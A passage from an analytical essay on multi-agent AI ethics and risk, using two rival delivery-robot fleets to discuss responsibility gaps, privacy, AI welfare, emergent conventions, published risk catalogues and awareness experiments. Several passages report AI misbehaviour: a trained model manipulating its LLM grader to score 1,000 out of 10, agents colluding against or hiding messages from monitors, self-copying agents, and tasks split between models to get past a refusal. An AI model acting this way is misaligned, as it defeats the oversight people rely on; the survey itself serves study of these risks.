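In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue that responsibility gaps can't exist. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can only be a reason to do what is possible. So blame can't be fitting when nobody can be blamed. They say an apparent gap is either an accident, for which nobody is to blame, or a case of indirect blame. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but he could have decided not to drive. Similarly, engineers may be to blame for a crash that happens years later and far away.

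They also reject the comparison with a human wrongdoer in Himmelreich's definition. They think a machine without moral understanding is more like a small child, and we don't feel that blame is missing when a small child breaks something.

The first argument is a little hasty because it depends on a particular use of the word "fitting". A bereaved family could coherently think that someone ought to answer for the ferry even if no individual did enough wrong to deserve it. But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also make a useful practical suggestion, which is to look for control gaps. These exist when an agent's actual control over what it does falls short of the moral control it should have, or at least imitate. If the dispatchers can exchange customers' delivery records but nothing makes them treat medical deliveries as confidential, there is a control gap, and an assessor can find it before anyone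 gets hurt. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list four ways to close such gaps: giving the agent moral agency, giving people meaningful control over it, building safety barriers around it, and restricting where and how it operates.

With two firms, each can still say that the other should have closed the gap. People can also choose to take responsibility for things for which they are not strictly blameworthy, a solution that Nyholm, Lang and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) discuss for opaque healthcare AI. A single hospital can do this more easily than two competitors, since each competitor has a reason to wait for the other to go first.

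### Several responsible parties, or none

Joint decisions can also leave too many parties responsible. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, count an agent as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. They call it diffusion of responsibility when more than one agent is responsible.

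Suppose robots may use a lane beside a building site only if Alder's dispatcher agrees and then Rowan's does too. If both agree and a robot injures a builder, both are responsible, because either could have refused. Naumov and Tao prove that two agents who decide in turn can avoid this diffusion of responsibility only if one of them is a dictator, meaning that it can bring about any possible decision by itself. With more agents, the only way to avoid it is an "elected dictatorship", in which the group's moves always lead to a point where one agent can decide alone. For example, the town could assign each lane to one firm.

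The theorem assumes that every agent sees all earlier moves, so it doesn't cover simultaneous votes. Naumov and Tao mention a majority vote by paper ballot as a way to avoid both diffusion and dictatorship. But if three agents vote at once, any two can outvote the third, so no single agent can be sure of preventing a result. By the same definition, nobody is responsible, which leaves a responsibility gap.

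Dividing responsibility between firms is not clearly worse than appointing a dictator, which would let one firm decide where its competitor's robots go. When two firms are responsible, an injured builder can claim compensation from either. The division does harm when each firm blames the other and neither pays.

Agents could sort out who did what by asking each other. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, want software agents to give accounts of their behaviour and demand them from others. They draw on a three-phase description of accountability in which an agent reports what it did, the other party questions it and assesses its answers, and that party then decides whether to impose a sanction. Rowan's dispatcher might ask why six Alder robots blocked a doorway, learn that Alder's map was out of date, and send a correction. Cranefield and Oren are as interested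 in this kind of learning as in blame.

This would be useful for routine mishaps. It is less convincing for serious ones, because the dispatchers might accept each other's excuses, especially if both run on the same model. *Agents of Chaos* also reports that agents do not reliably behave as if they were accountable to their owners. A controller would need to be able to read the accounts and check them against an independent record. One example is the "ethical black box" that List borrows from Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, which logs a robot's sensor data and internal status like a flight recorder.

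### Data that reaches agents the person never dealt with

A robot's black box helps investigators but also stores more information about the people the robot passes. Any single robot with a camera raises this privacy problem. When there are two or more agents, one can also learn about a person from another agent that she has never dealt with.

The best argument for treating this as a separate wrong comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy as contextual integrity. On this account, information comes with expectations about who will pass it to whom and on what terms, and breaching them violates privacy even if the information was never secret. Suppose that, to get her shopping brought to the right door, a customer tells Alder's robot that she uses a stair lift. If Alder's dispatcher passes this on so that Rowan's robots can allow more time at her door, the new use may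 help her, but she didn't agree to the recipient or the purpose.

Asking her each time wouldn't work, since the fleets might exchange data hundreds of times a day. Asking once, in advance, isn't much better, because agents can join the network later and some of what the agents learn will be inferences nobody could have listed on the consent form. Withdrawing consent is also harder with several agents. Alder can delete her record, but Rowan's dispatcher may already have used it to change a delivery schedule, and the schedule would still reveal something about her.

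Agents may start sharing data without anyone having arranged it, which weakens the usual reply that firms have always passed data to subcontractors under contracts that limit its use. Those contracts name their parties in advance. A second reply is that sharing can reduce surveillance. If one robot reports that a pavement is blocked, forty others needn't film it, but this reduces surveillance only if the report leaves out the footage. Collaborative awareness is selective by definition, and this selectivity protects privacy as long as people decide what the agents may select. Limiting the data flows themselves makes more sense than relying on consent.

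### Whether the agents could have welfare

The concerns above are about harm to people. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that some AI systems might themselves become capable of being harmed. They don't claim that any current system is conscious, but they see a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future. They therefore argue that companies should acknowledge the issue, start assessing their systems, and prepare policies for treating them with appropriate concern.

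The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness probably depends on being a living organism, in which case a program wouldn't be conscious however intelligently it behaved. Jaan Aru, Matthew Larkum and Mac Shine (2023) argue that large language models lack the rich sensory contact with the world that animals have, as well as features of the mammalian brain linked to consciousness. The sensory argument is weaker for a delivery robot, which has cameras and a body, though cameras are still much more limited than an animal's senses. These doubts are a reason to assign a low probability to consciousness in artificial agents, but a low probability can still justify precaution, so the disagreement is partly about how burdensome precautions would be.

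The question of whether AI systems have welfare arises for a single system as much as for a society of them, but there are more ways to cause harm in a society. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that most of a model's interactions may eventually be with other models. If models have welfare, it could depend heavily on how they treat each other. Cassel and colleagues use the term "welfare regard" for a disposition to consider another's welfare for its own sake. Experiments have begun to measure how much of it models appear to show.

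Welfare regard could conflict with oversight. Earlier work on AI welfare lists confinement, surveillance, modification and shutdown as potential harms to an AI system, and these are also standard ways to control one. An agent that cared about another might shield it from overseers. Developers often use one model to monitor another, which fails if the two collude. Cassel and colleagues stress that nobody has shown a link between welfare regard and such collusion in current models, and that considerate treatment might also make agents safer.

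Another concern is whether the group itself could have experiences. Elamrani (2025), in *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*, recounts a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block in which a hundred billion people each play the part of one neuron and signal to each other by radio, together reproducing the organisation of a brain. Block finds it implausible that this crowd would have experiences of its own. Those who think that the right organisation is all that matters for consciousness have to accept that it might, and that a large enough swarm of agents with that organisation might too.

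Whether a group agent has welfare also depends on what welfare is. Cassel and colleagues distinguish theories that define welfare as good and bad experiences from theories that define it as satisfied preferences. If welfare is satisfied preferences, a group agent might have it without feeling anything, since it has goals. But few people think that frustrating a supermarket chain's expansion plans wrongs the chain itself, so having goals does not seem to be enough to make an agent matter morally for its own sake. Legal rights, however, do not require welfare. Companies can own property and make contracts because the economy needs them to, and List considers extending limited rights to AI systems on the same grounds.

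### Whether "awareness" is a safer word

Because the debate about consciousness is unlikely to end soon, Meertens and colleagues prefer to evaluate awareness. People usually treat consciousness as either present or absent, but awareness comes in degrees, so an evaluator can compare a swarm of drones with a medical image classifier. The researchers also worry that people who attribute consciousness to a system may trust it differently or feel they owe it something.

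Researchers have interpreted a 2024 survey by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming on AI consciousness in different ways. Meertens and colleagues cite it as a sign that the idea of conscious language models has little public support, because most participants rejected even the description "somewhat an experience". Elamrani cites it, among other surveys, as evidence that many people think AI may already have some form of consciousness. Both readings have some support, since only about a third of participants ruled out any experience at all. Participants who used language models more also tended to attribute more consciousness to them.

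The term "awareness" is a problem because many people take it to imply consciousness. Evers, Farisco and colleagues (2024), in *Preliminaries to artificial consciousness*, treat awareness as a component of consciousness. They describe an aware system as one that processes information and uses it intentionally to achieve goals, and write that this "may be taken to suggest also non-zero subjective experience". Meertens and colleagues define awareness in very similar terms but do not mean to suggest subjective experience.

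Evers and colleagues go further and say that a system capable of subjective experience also attaches a value to the information it processes. Read literally, this would include an Alder robot that scores every route by cost, so they presumably mean something more demanding. They also warn against inferring consciousness from a theory that hasn't been independently tested. If a researcher measured how much information the two fleets integrate and concluded that the network was conscious, that conclusion would depend entirely on the theory linking integration to consciousness.

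The word is therefore safe when it is defined, but much less so in an advertisement. This is also true for a single robot, but "the swarm is aware" carries an extra risk because it suggests that the robots have a single mind, when they may only share a list. Alder would do better to tell its customers that its robots exchange positions.

### Conventions that no person chose

Agents that meet repeatedly may settle on a convention without any instruction. Suppose two robots meet on a pavement. Each gains 3 if both keep to the shopfront side, 2 if both keep to the kerb, and 0 if they choose different sides and block each other. If a share *p* of all robots keeps to the shopfronts, a robot can expect to gain 3*p* there and 2(1 − *p*) at the kerb. The shopfront side is better for it whenever *p* is above 0.4, so a modest early lead can determine which side becomes the convention.

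Blind pedestrians often follow the building line with a cane, and these numbers don't include the inconvenience to them. If Alder notices the problem and moves its forty robots to the kerb, half of the eighty robots are still at the shopfronts. The expected payoff is then 1.5 for a robot at the shopfronts and 1 for one at the kerb, so robots that learn from their results will gradually return to the shopfronts. The firms would have to move their robots at the same time, or the town would have to impose a rule. This concern is specific to groups because an assessor who tested a single robot would not see the convention.

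Most human conventions have no author either, and nobody thinks that this alone makes them wrong. But people live with the conventions they follow and can complain about them, whereas the robots bear none of the burden their convention places on the blind pedestrian.

Pradeep Murukannaiah, Nirav Ajmeri, Catholijn Jonker and Munindar Singh set out a research programme for problems of this kind in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems* (2020). They criticise AI ethics for concentrating on individual agents, such as a car that must choose whom to hit or an algorithm that makes biased decisions. They prefer to treat agents as helpers of people and organisations, within a system with both social and technical controls. They ask how to build a system that reflects its stakeholders' values and agents that function well within it. For the two fleets, the hard part is deciding who counts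 as a stakeholder. If the designers consulted only the firms and their customers, the shopfront convention would stay in place.

Accountability between agents could even entrench the convention that harms pedestrians. Cranefield and Oren list the spread of norms as one benefit of agents holding each other accountable. But if Rowan's dispatcher demands an explanation whenever an Alder robot uses the kerb, it is enforcing that convention. Someone outside the two fleets needs to be able to challenge it.

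### Who gains and who pays

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks quote Karen Yeung's warning, in a 2019 Council of Europe study, that large technology companies could reap the benefits of AI-driven platforms without the accompanying burdens. They answer that this is not a loophole, because a company that deliberately exploited it would be indirectly to blame. That may be right about blame, but it doesn't settle who bears the burdens. For example, people who never order anything still have to walk around delivery robots, whether one company runs them or two.

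Energy use is another burden that falls partly on outsiders, and communication between agents adds to it. If every robot exchanged data with every other, doubling the number of robots from forty to eighty would roughly quadruple the number of pairs, from 780 to 3,160. A shared list or a limit on range avoids most of these exchanges. Short radio messages use little energy, so dispatchers that run a large model each time they negotiate are the greater concern.

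Exclusion is more clearly a problem of groups. Suppose the town's shops begin to take orders from dispatchers automatically but still let customers phone. As more orders arrive through agents, each phone call costs more to answer, and eventually some shops stop taking calls. Customers without smartphones then lose a service that worked for them, and small shops that can't afford an agent disappear from the dispatchers' lists, even though no single agent has refused to serve anyone. Agents may also reduce exclusion, for example by taking spoken orders from people who can't read a website. Which effect is larger will depend on whether shops have to keep another way to order.

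Dependence on the network also makes its failures more harmful. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* describes the responsibility gap as especially problematic when an agent becomes systemically important in a fragile network. If the pharmacy, Alder and Rowan all relied on one scheduling agent and it failed, patients would go without medicine whichever firm they had chosen.

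## Expert catalogues of failures between agents

Several research groups have listed ways that agents can fail together, such as when a scheduling agent that a whole town depends on breaks down. Their lists differ in whose agents they cover, how the groups found the failures and which harms they include.

### The risk map that EMERGE planned

EMERGE, the EU project on collaborative awareness, planned such a catalogue from the beginning. CORDIS lists it as deliverable D2.2, "Map of risks in AI-systems", a taxonomy and assessment of "the risks raised by failures of collaborative awareness", with guidelines for mitigating them. It was due in month 12, at the end of the first reporting period, which ran from October 2022 to September 2023 according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*.

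The entry for D2.2 is a single sentence and names no categories, so it offers little to compare with other catalogues. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2* better shows what concerned the team. The researchers first studied how people deal with collectively aware AI, including whether they exploit it and whom they hold responsible. They later documented ethical risks in experiments with more than 3,000 participants and wrote guidelines on trust, transparency and robustness. Other groups' catalogues mostly focus on what agents do to each other.

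### Three ways for agents to fail together

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by whether the agents have the same goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Not all of its 44 authors endorse every claim in it. They drew on real events and earlier research, ran some small experiments, and left out any risk that would arise in much the same way with a single system.

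Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same goal. To demonstrate it, the team trained one language model to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as American drivers do, and another to pull over to the left, following an Indian convention. Either rule works when everyone follows it, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. These figures don't indicate how often real vehicles would block an ambulance, because the team trained the models to follow conflicting rules.

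Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, for any outcome that the agents could have made better for at least one of them without making it worse for another. Conflict in this sense does not require hostility. For example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If every assistant does this, the restaurants appear full but end up half empty.

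Collusion is cooperation that harms others or that nobody authorized. German petrol stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two sellers and by 9% across all markets with competition. Hammond and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude. The evidence is circumstantial, since an algorithm that only predicts demand better might also raise margins. But the increase was larger in markets with two sellers, where a cartel is in theory easiest to sustain.

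Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about each other. Conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because these failures arise from the agents' goals.

Reducing one kind of failure can also increase another. Anderson points out that agents trained to work under an orchestrating agent may defer to a group too readily, which makes collusion more likely. Training agents to compete may teach them to exploit or threaten each other. Rewarding each agent for its own contribution to a joint task gives it a reason to exaggerate that contribution and hide its work from the others.

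### Seven conditions behind the failures

Hammond and colleagues also describe seven risk factors, conditions that make failures more likely or more severe. They stress that these overlap and that there may be others.

The first is information asymmetry, where one agent knows something relevant that another doesn't. Suppose Alder has booked a loading bay that is worth £2 to it. The most Rowan would pay for it is either £4 or £10, and Alder considers the two equally likely. If Alder asks for just under £4, Rowan always accepts and Alder gains almost £2. If it asks for just under £10, Rowan accepts half the time and Alder gains almost £4 on average. Alder therefore asks for the higher price, and half the time the bay stays with the firm that values it less. Cleverer dispatchers wouldn't solve this, because Rowan has reason to conceal what the bay is worth to it.

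Network effects arise from how agents are connected. In another of the team's experiments, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or in a humorous tone. After each rewrite, the model answered ten factual questions per article using the new text. Its accuracy fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. If the loss was even, each rewrite removed only about 6% of the remaining correct answers, which an editor checking a single step might well accept.

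Selection pressures determine which kinds of agent survive training and the market. Suppose a firm keeps only dispatchers that complete more deliveries than their rival. A dispatcher that gives up one delivery to make its rival lose three improves its relative position, so this rule would favour spite. A firm that counted only its own deliveries would not reward this.

Destabilising dynamics appear when agents keep adjusting to each other. In 2011, two simple pricing bots on Amazon raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. If one seller always asks 1% less than the other, and the other always asks 25% more than the first, each round of adjustments multiplies both prices by 0.99 × 1.25 = 1.2375. A $50 book would pass $24 million after 62 rounds, although neither rule is unreasonable by itself. The consequences are larger in financial markets. In May 2010, the US stock market lost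 about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms had contributed to the crash but hadn't caused it.

The fifth factor, commitment and trust, can cause harm in two opposite ways. Agents that can't make binding promises may miss agreements that would benefit everyone, but an agent that can bind itself can also make credible threats. The Soviet Union built a system known as "Dead Hand" to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leaders could no longer order one. It was meant to deter an attack, which it could do only if people had little chance to stop the launch, but that also made a false alarm so dangerous.

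Emergent agency means that a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has. For instance, moderation bots that each try to increase engagement might together shift a population's political views in a consistent direction. Hammond and colleagues have no case study for this factor and call their discussion of it speculative.

Finally, multi-agent security covers attacks that require several agents. In one experiment, an adversary split harmful tasks between a capable model that refused dangerous requests and a weaker one that didn't. Each model alone produced vulnerable code less than 3% of the time, but together they did so 43% of the time.

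The team also tested whether a model would attack another model that was grading it. They trained a small Llama model on 120 invented documents that mentioned how certain instructions can manipulate language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. When told that another language model would score the reviews, it tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases, and obtained scores of 1,000 on a scale that ended at 10. It never tried this when told that a person would score them. Hammond and colleagues describe the attacks as unprompted, which is fair in that nobody asked for them, but the model had learned the technique from its training documents.

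Their shorter list of ethical implications includes the loss of privacy, the spread of accountability over many parties, "agentic inequality" (people with stronger agents can out-negotiate everyone else), and unfairness that accumulates. If three agents in a row each approve applicants from one district 90% as often as other applicants, those from the district get through all three only 73% as often. Two recommendation systems can similarly reinforce each other, as each adapts to beliefs the other helped form.

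### Failures inside one organisation

Many of these failures can happen without a rival firm. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) covers systems in which one organisation controls every agent. The researchers, from Gradient Institute in Australia, selected six failure modes that they consider especially important in this setting. Suppose that Alder replaces its dispatcher with separate agents for taking orders, planning routes, charging the robots and writing to customers.

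- In a cascading reliability failure, one agent passes its errors on to the next. If five agents in a chain each get 95% of cases right, and none corrects an earlier mistake, the whole chain gets only 77% right.
- In a communication failure, agents misread a message, lose part of it or get stuck in a loop. The route planner might take "leave it with number 9" as the customer's own address.
- Monoculture collapse occurs when agents built on similar models all fail on the same input.
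- Conformity bias leads agents to confirm each other's errors when they should be checking them.
- With a deficient theory of mind, an agent makes wrong assumptions about what another one knows, wants or will do. The route planner might not mention a long diversion because it assumes that the charging agent knows about it, and robots then run out of power on the way.
- Mixed motives can cause trouble even under one owner. If Alder judges the charging agent by full batteries and the route planner by fast deliveries, they will compete for the same robots.

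Deficient theory of mind comes closest to what EMERGE calls a failure of collaborative awareness. If the route planner is wrong about what the charging agent knows, a shared channel will not help until the planner realises it has something to report.

Reid and colleagues emphasised unreliable agents over deceptive ones because in 2025 they thought agents' lack of ability was the greater risk to most organisations. They warned that this could change. They treated privacy breaches and the loss of human skills as related concerns, outside the six failure modes. They didn't assess how bad any failure would be, since that depends on what the organisation uses its agents for.

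### Who can act when agents belong to different firms

A year later, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute looked beyond single organisations. Their 2026 framework for the Australian government sorts deployments into three tiers by the minimum level of common governance among the agents. They based it on published research and consulted people in industry.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | Example from the two fleets | Who can act |
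|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | Alder's own agents plan a delivery together | Alder alone |
| Federated governance | Several organisations under agreed rules | Alder and Rowan use a shared list of closed lanes, under a contract | Each firm for its own agents, both for the rules |
| Open environment | No central authority | Alder's dispatcher negotiates with unknown shopping agents on the internet | Alder for its own exposure, but otherwise only public bodies, infrastructure providers and firms acting together |

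The same dispatcher could be in all three tiers on one morning, so a firm has to classify each connection separately. If an outside agent spreads false reports of closed lanes, Alder can stop reading the list, but it can't switch off the agent. For each risk, Reid and colleagues identify who can act, and where no existing body can, they describe the gap. This makes the framework more useful to a regulator than a plain list of failures.

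The 2026 framework also covers more capable agents than the 2025 one. It includes agents that hide messages from their monitors, communication that gradually becomes incomprehensible to people, and populations of agents that copy themselves or take over shared infrastructure. It is deliberately incomplete and gives more weight to failures supported by evidence.

Reid and colleagues do not examine cases where the people behind an agent break the agreed rules, an exclusion that matters a great deal for rival firms. If Rowan's manager secretly tells the dispatcher to keep Alder's position data for a year, the agents are working as instructed, and the framework does not cover this failure.

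### Scenarios in a power grid and a welfare system

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, examine harm on a much larger scale. They call a risk systemic if it could affect a large part of society, whether suddenly, like a blackout, or slowly, like growing political polarisation. Working at the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in Berlin, they reviewed existing research and then constructed two scenarios. They consider Hammond and colleagues' catalogue the closest to their own, but generalise many of its risks and add others, such as those from agents exiting a system.

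The first scenario is a smart grid, an electricity network that software helps to balance. Darius and colleagues identify four patterns in it: herding among trading agents, tacit collusion, chaotic markets, and communication that the agents develop themselves. As a small example of herding, suppose that 10,000 home batteries each draw 5 kilowatts while charging, and that each battery's agent picks the hour when power was cheapest the night before.

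1. On Monday night, power is cheapest at 2 a.m.
2. On Tuesday, every battery charges at 2 a.m. This adds 50 megawatts of demand and pushes up the price.
3. On Wednesday, the agents avoid 2 a.m. and all choose 3 a.m., which was the cheapest hour on Tuesday.
4. The peak keeps moving, and the agents never learn to spread the load.

Random delays and agents that use different rules would help here. But variety isn't a complete solution, because Darius and colleagues attribute the chaotic markets to interactions among agents that differ.

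Collusion and communication can also support each other. An agent that sells power might offer a tiny amount at an odd price whenever it is about to hold back supply. If other sellers learn that this offer usually precedes a cut in supply and raise their own prices in response, the offer has become a signal, and a regulator who searched the agents' messages for an agreement would not find one.

The second scenario is about social welfare. Darius and colleagues start from social norms that emerge among agents and arrive at what they call implicit social scoring. A simple version might go like this:

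1. A benefits agent records that a claimant missed an appointment. She was in hospital, but the record doesn't mention it.
2. A housing agent receives the record and moves her down its list, because past applicants with missed appointments took longer to process.
3. An employment agent sees that she has no settled address and sends her fewer vacancies.
4. The benefits agent sees how few jobs she has applied for and marks her as uncooperative.

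No one has calculated a score for this woman, but the agents treat her as if she had a low one. If she complains to the housing office, staff can correct their own list, but that won't change what the other two agents have concluded. Each agency could also truthfully say that it doesn't score people.

Darius and colleagues define risk by the probability of an event and the extent of its impact, which they say is usually financial. That works reasonably well for a blackout, but unfair treatment by a welfare office is much harder to put a price on. Because they focus on society as a whole, a serious harm to a few people also may not count as systemic.

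### A catalogue of catalogues

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, took their entries from other people's lists. They retrieved 17,288 records, screened 7,945 with the help of software that estimated when further screening was unlikely to find anything relevant, and read 91 documents in full. Of these, 43 qualified. They later added 31 that experts suggested, for a total of 74 frameworks with 1,725 entries.

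The 1,725 entries describe fewer separate dangers than that, because frameworks overlap and both a general category such as "privacy risks" and a more specific one within it count as entries. Slattery and colleagues sorted the entries by cause and into 24 kinds of harm. Category 7.6, multi-agent risks, covers conflict, collusion, cascading failures, selection pressures, new security vulnerabilities, and a lack of shared information and trust.

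Only 7% of the frameworks mention multi-agent risks, and 3% mention the welfare or rights of AI systems. Slattery and colleagues take this as a sign that future frameworks should cover more. The figure for multi-agent risks may be low partly because they excluded documents that dealt with only one category of risk. These percentages measure experts' attention to a risk rather than how often the harm occurs.

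### Where the catalogues agree and what they leave out

| Catalogue | Failures it shares with others | Harms it omits or sets aside | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | Conflict, collusion, spreading errors, shared weaknesses | Environmental harm and the agents' own welfare are not on its list of ethical issues | Named briefly, then set aside |
| Reid and colleagues, 2025 | Spreading errors, shared weaknesses, conflicting goals | The severity of any harm; privacy is only a related concern | Efficiency mentioned, not weighed |
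| Reid and colleagues, 2026 | Collusion, conflicting incentives, new abilities in groups | Harm by people who break agreed rules; agents' dealings with people are not the focus | Mentioned as a reason to deploy agents |
| Darius and colleagues | Collusion, herding, unstable feedback | Harm that doesn't reach a large part of society | Mentioned in the introduction |
| Slattery and colleagues | Conflict, collusion, cascading failures, security | Environmental harm and AI welfare have their own categories, separate from multi-agent risk | Not counted |

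The catalogues agree most on failures caused by a group's structure, such as spreading errors and conflicting goals. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the catalogues were independent, because the compilers read each other's work. Slattery and colleagues' definition of multi-agent risk closely resembles Hammond and colleagues' scheme. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), which classifies safety tests, also cites Hammond and colleagues in its section on multi-agent risks.

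None of the catalogues weighs benefits against harms. Hammond and colleagues admit that they almost entirely neglect the advantages, which they think could include greater robustness, better cooperation and more widely shared gains. A town council that used only these lists would find several reasons to stop Alder and Rowan from exchanging positions, but nothing about the collisions that the exchange prevents. It could then ban the exchange and make the pavements more dangerous.

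Separating risks into categories can also hide relevant harms. Slattery and colleagues put environmental harm in a different part of their scheme from multi-agent risk, so an assessor who looked up only the multi-agent category would miss the energy that agents use to negotiate with each other. They acknowledge that their repository doesn't capture interactions between risks, which is a serious limitation because multi-agent risk consists largely of interactions.

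### Why a catalogue cannot show likelihood or completeness

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues distinguish a failure mode, which is a way a system can go wrong, from a risk, which also depends on how likely the failure is and how much harm it would do. Estimating the likelihood requires counting every occasion on which agents could have failed, but catalogues leave out the occasions on which nothing went wrong. If Alder and Rowan exchange positions for a thousand days without trouble, no one adds an entry. The same failure can also do different amounts of harm, since a parcel sent to the wrong address could contain biscuits or insulin.

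Adding up the entries doesn't help either, because one event can involve several risk factors. Hammond and colleagues describe how three could combine in a single conflict, which might begin with private information, escalate through unstable feedback and then continue because neither side trusts the other.

A catalogue is also difficult to check against later events. When the catalogue appeared in February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* stated that most of the dynamics in it had not yet emerged. In August 2026, Anderson, who works for the foundation, argued that the catalogue had anticipated several prominent incidents in which agents coordinated to attack real systems. This counts in the catalogue's favour, but a category as broad as collusion would fit many possible incidents, and a fair test would also count the predicted failures that never happened.

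The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes the AI Risk Repository as comprehensive. A method biologists use to estimate how many animals they have missed helps to explain why this is hard to establish for a list of risks. Suppose one team lists 20 failures, another lists 15, and 10 are on both lists. If the teams worked independently, the first team's list contains about two thirds of all failures, because it contains two thirds of the second team's. The estimated total is then 20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

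If the second team copied five of the ten shared entries from the first, it found only ten failures by itself, five of which were on the first list, and the estimate rises to 20 × 10 / 5 = 40. Copying therefore makes the lists look more complete than they are. Even the higher figure assumes that every failure is equally easy to find, which is unlikely, since many depend on local details. An expert who had never seen the town's streets, for example, would have little reason to list the shopfront convention that hinders blind pedestrians.

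## Experiments with robots that share what they sense

Unlike a catalogue of failures, an experiment can show how much sharing helps if it runs the same robots on the same task with and without the shared information. EMERGE measures awareness this way. Bacciu and colleagues hold that nobody can measure awareness directly, so they measure how much a system's performance changes when it gains a particular capacity, such as knowing where the other robots are.

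### What a test of awareness needs

Meertens and colleagues set four requirements for evaluating awareness:

- The tasks should suit the system's domain. A navigation course for delivery robots is useless for a program that classifies medical images.
- The evaluation should cover several dimensions, because a system can be strong on one and weak on another.
- It should work at any scale. The evaluator shouldn't assume in advance that the right unit is the single robot or the whole swarm.
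- It should predict how well the system will do particular tasks, but also measure general abilities, so that different systems can be compared.

They count something as an ability only if the system succeeds reliably, in varied conditions and not by luck. A robot that crosses one car park on a sunny day has completed a task, but it may not be able to navigate in general. An evaluator should therefore test each ability with several tasks and check whether the system copes with disturbances and new conditions.

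Their five dimensions are provisional. Spatial awareness covers abilities such as mapping and tracking, and temporal awareness covers sequence, duration and prediction. Self-awareness here means only monitoring one's own physical state, for example by noticing a damaged wheel. Metacognitive awareness is monitoring one's own processing, such as recognising when to ask for help. Agentive awareness is recognising which actions are possible, given the surroundings and the other agents.

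Meertens and colleagues leave the choice of tasks and metrics to whoever runs the evaluation, so their method is more a guide to designing a test than a finished test. The example profiles they publish are hypothetical.

### A profile for one robot and for its fleet

Alder could build a profile by picking one ability for each dimension, testing it in varied conditions and recording the share of trials that succeed. The values below are invented to illustrate the method.

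| Dimension | Ability tested | One robot | Fleet of forty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Knows about a blocked pavement before reaching it | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Temporal | Predicts arrival to within five minutes | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Self-awareness | Detects a faulty wheel | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Metacognitive | Flags its own wrong judgements | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Agentive | Gets through a narrow lane without a jam | 0.80 | 0.55 |

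The fleet does better on the first three because forty robots see more streets and can notice when a neighbour is drifting. It does worse at flagging mistakes because the robots copy each other's judgements, and worse in the lane because more robots need to use it.

Alder can use the profile to predict performance on a task that needs several of these abilities. A delivery that has to avoid roadworks by taking a narrow lane requires the first and the last. If the two are independent, the chance of success is 0.15 × 0.80 = 12% for a robot by itself and 0.90 × 0.55 = 50% for one in the fleet. When there are no roadworks, only the lane matters, and the robot by itself is more likely to succeed (80% against 55%). The averages over the five dimensions, 0.72 for the fleet and 0.58 for the single robot, would not show this.

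If only 35% of the fleet's deliveries past the roadworks succeed, the prediction is wrong and the two abilities probably aren't independent. Perhaps every robot that hears about the roadworks diverts into the same lane at once. Meertens and colleagues would regard such a finding as useful, because it shows that two aspects of awareness affect each other.

### When more information doesn't help

Lee, Meertens and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Examination of Awareness in Artificial Systems*, compared different amounts of awareness in a warehouse swarm. The robots knew either a box's exact location or only which quarter of the area it was in, and they could either detect a fault or diagnose it. The researchers report that the combination with the most information of both kinds wasn't the most efficient. They don't say how large the difference was or why it occurred. The result is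 a counterexample to the idea that more information is always better, but it doesn't show how much a designer should provide.

A more detailed experiment suggests one possible reason. Alboraei, Groves and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Urgency-aware Robot Swarm Intralogistics using Smart IoT Tags*, had three real robots move seven carriers, small platforms that stood in for warehouse goods, across an arena 3.75 metres square. A radio tag on each carrier broadcast how urgent it was, from 0 to 9. Each robot chose the carrier with the highest score:

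score = u × (α + p)

Here u is the urgency, and p measures closeness, falling from 9 for a carrier right beside the robot to 0 for one at least 3.6 metres away. Raising α gives urgency more influence relative to distance. With α = 0.7, a carrier of urgency 9 that is 2.4 metres away scores 9 × (0.7 + 3) = 33.3. One of urgency 3 that is 0.4 metres away scores 3 × (0.7 + 8) = 26.1, so the robot goes to the more distant one. Robots in the comparison group ignored urgency and went to the nearest carrier.

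| | Nearest first | α = 0.7 | α = 3 | α = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority alignment, real robots | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Deliveries per 100 seconds, real robots | 3.84 | 3.79 | 3.48 | 3.60 |
| Priority alignment, simulation | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Mean delay in simulation, in time steps | 2,638 | 2,767 | 2,820 | 2,947 |

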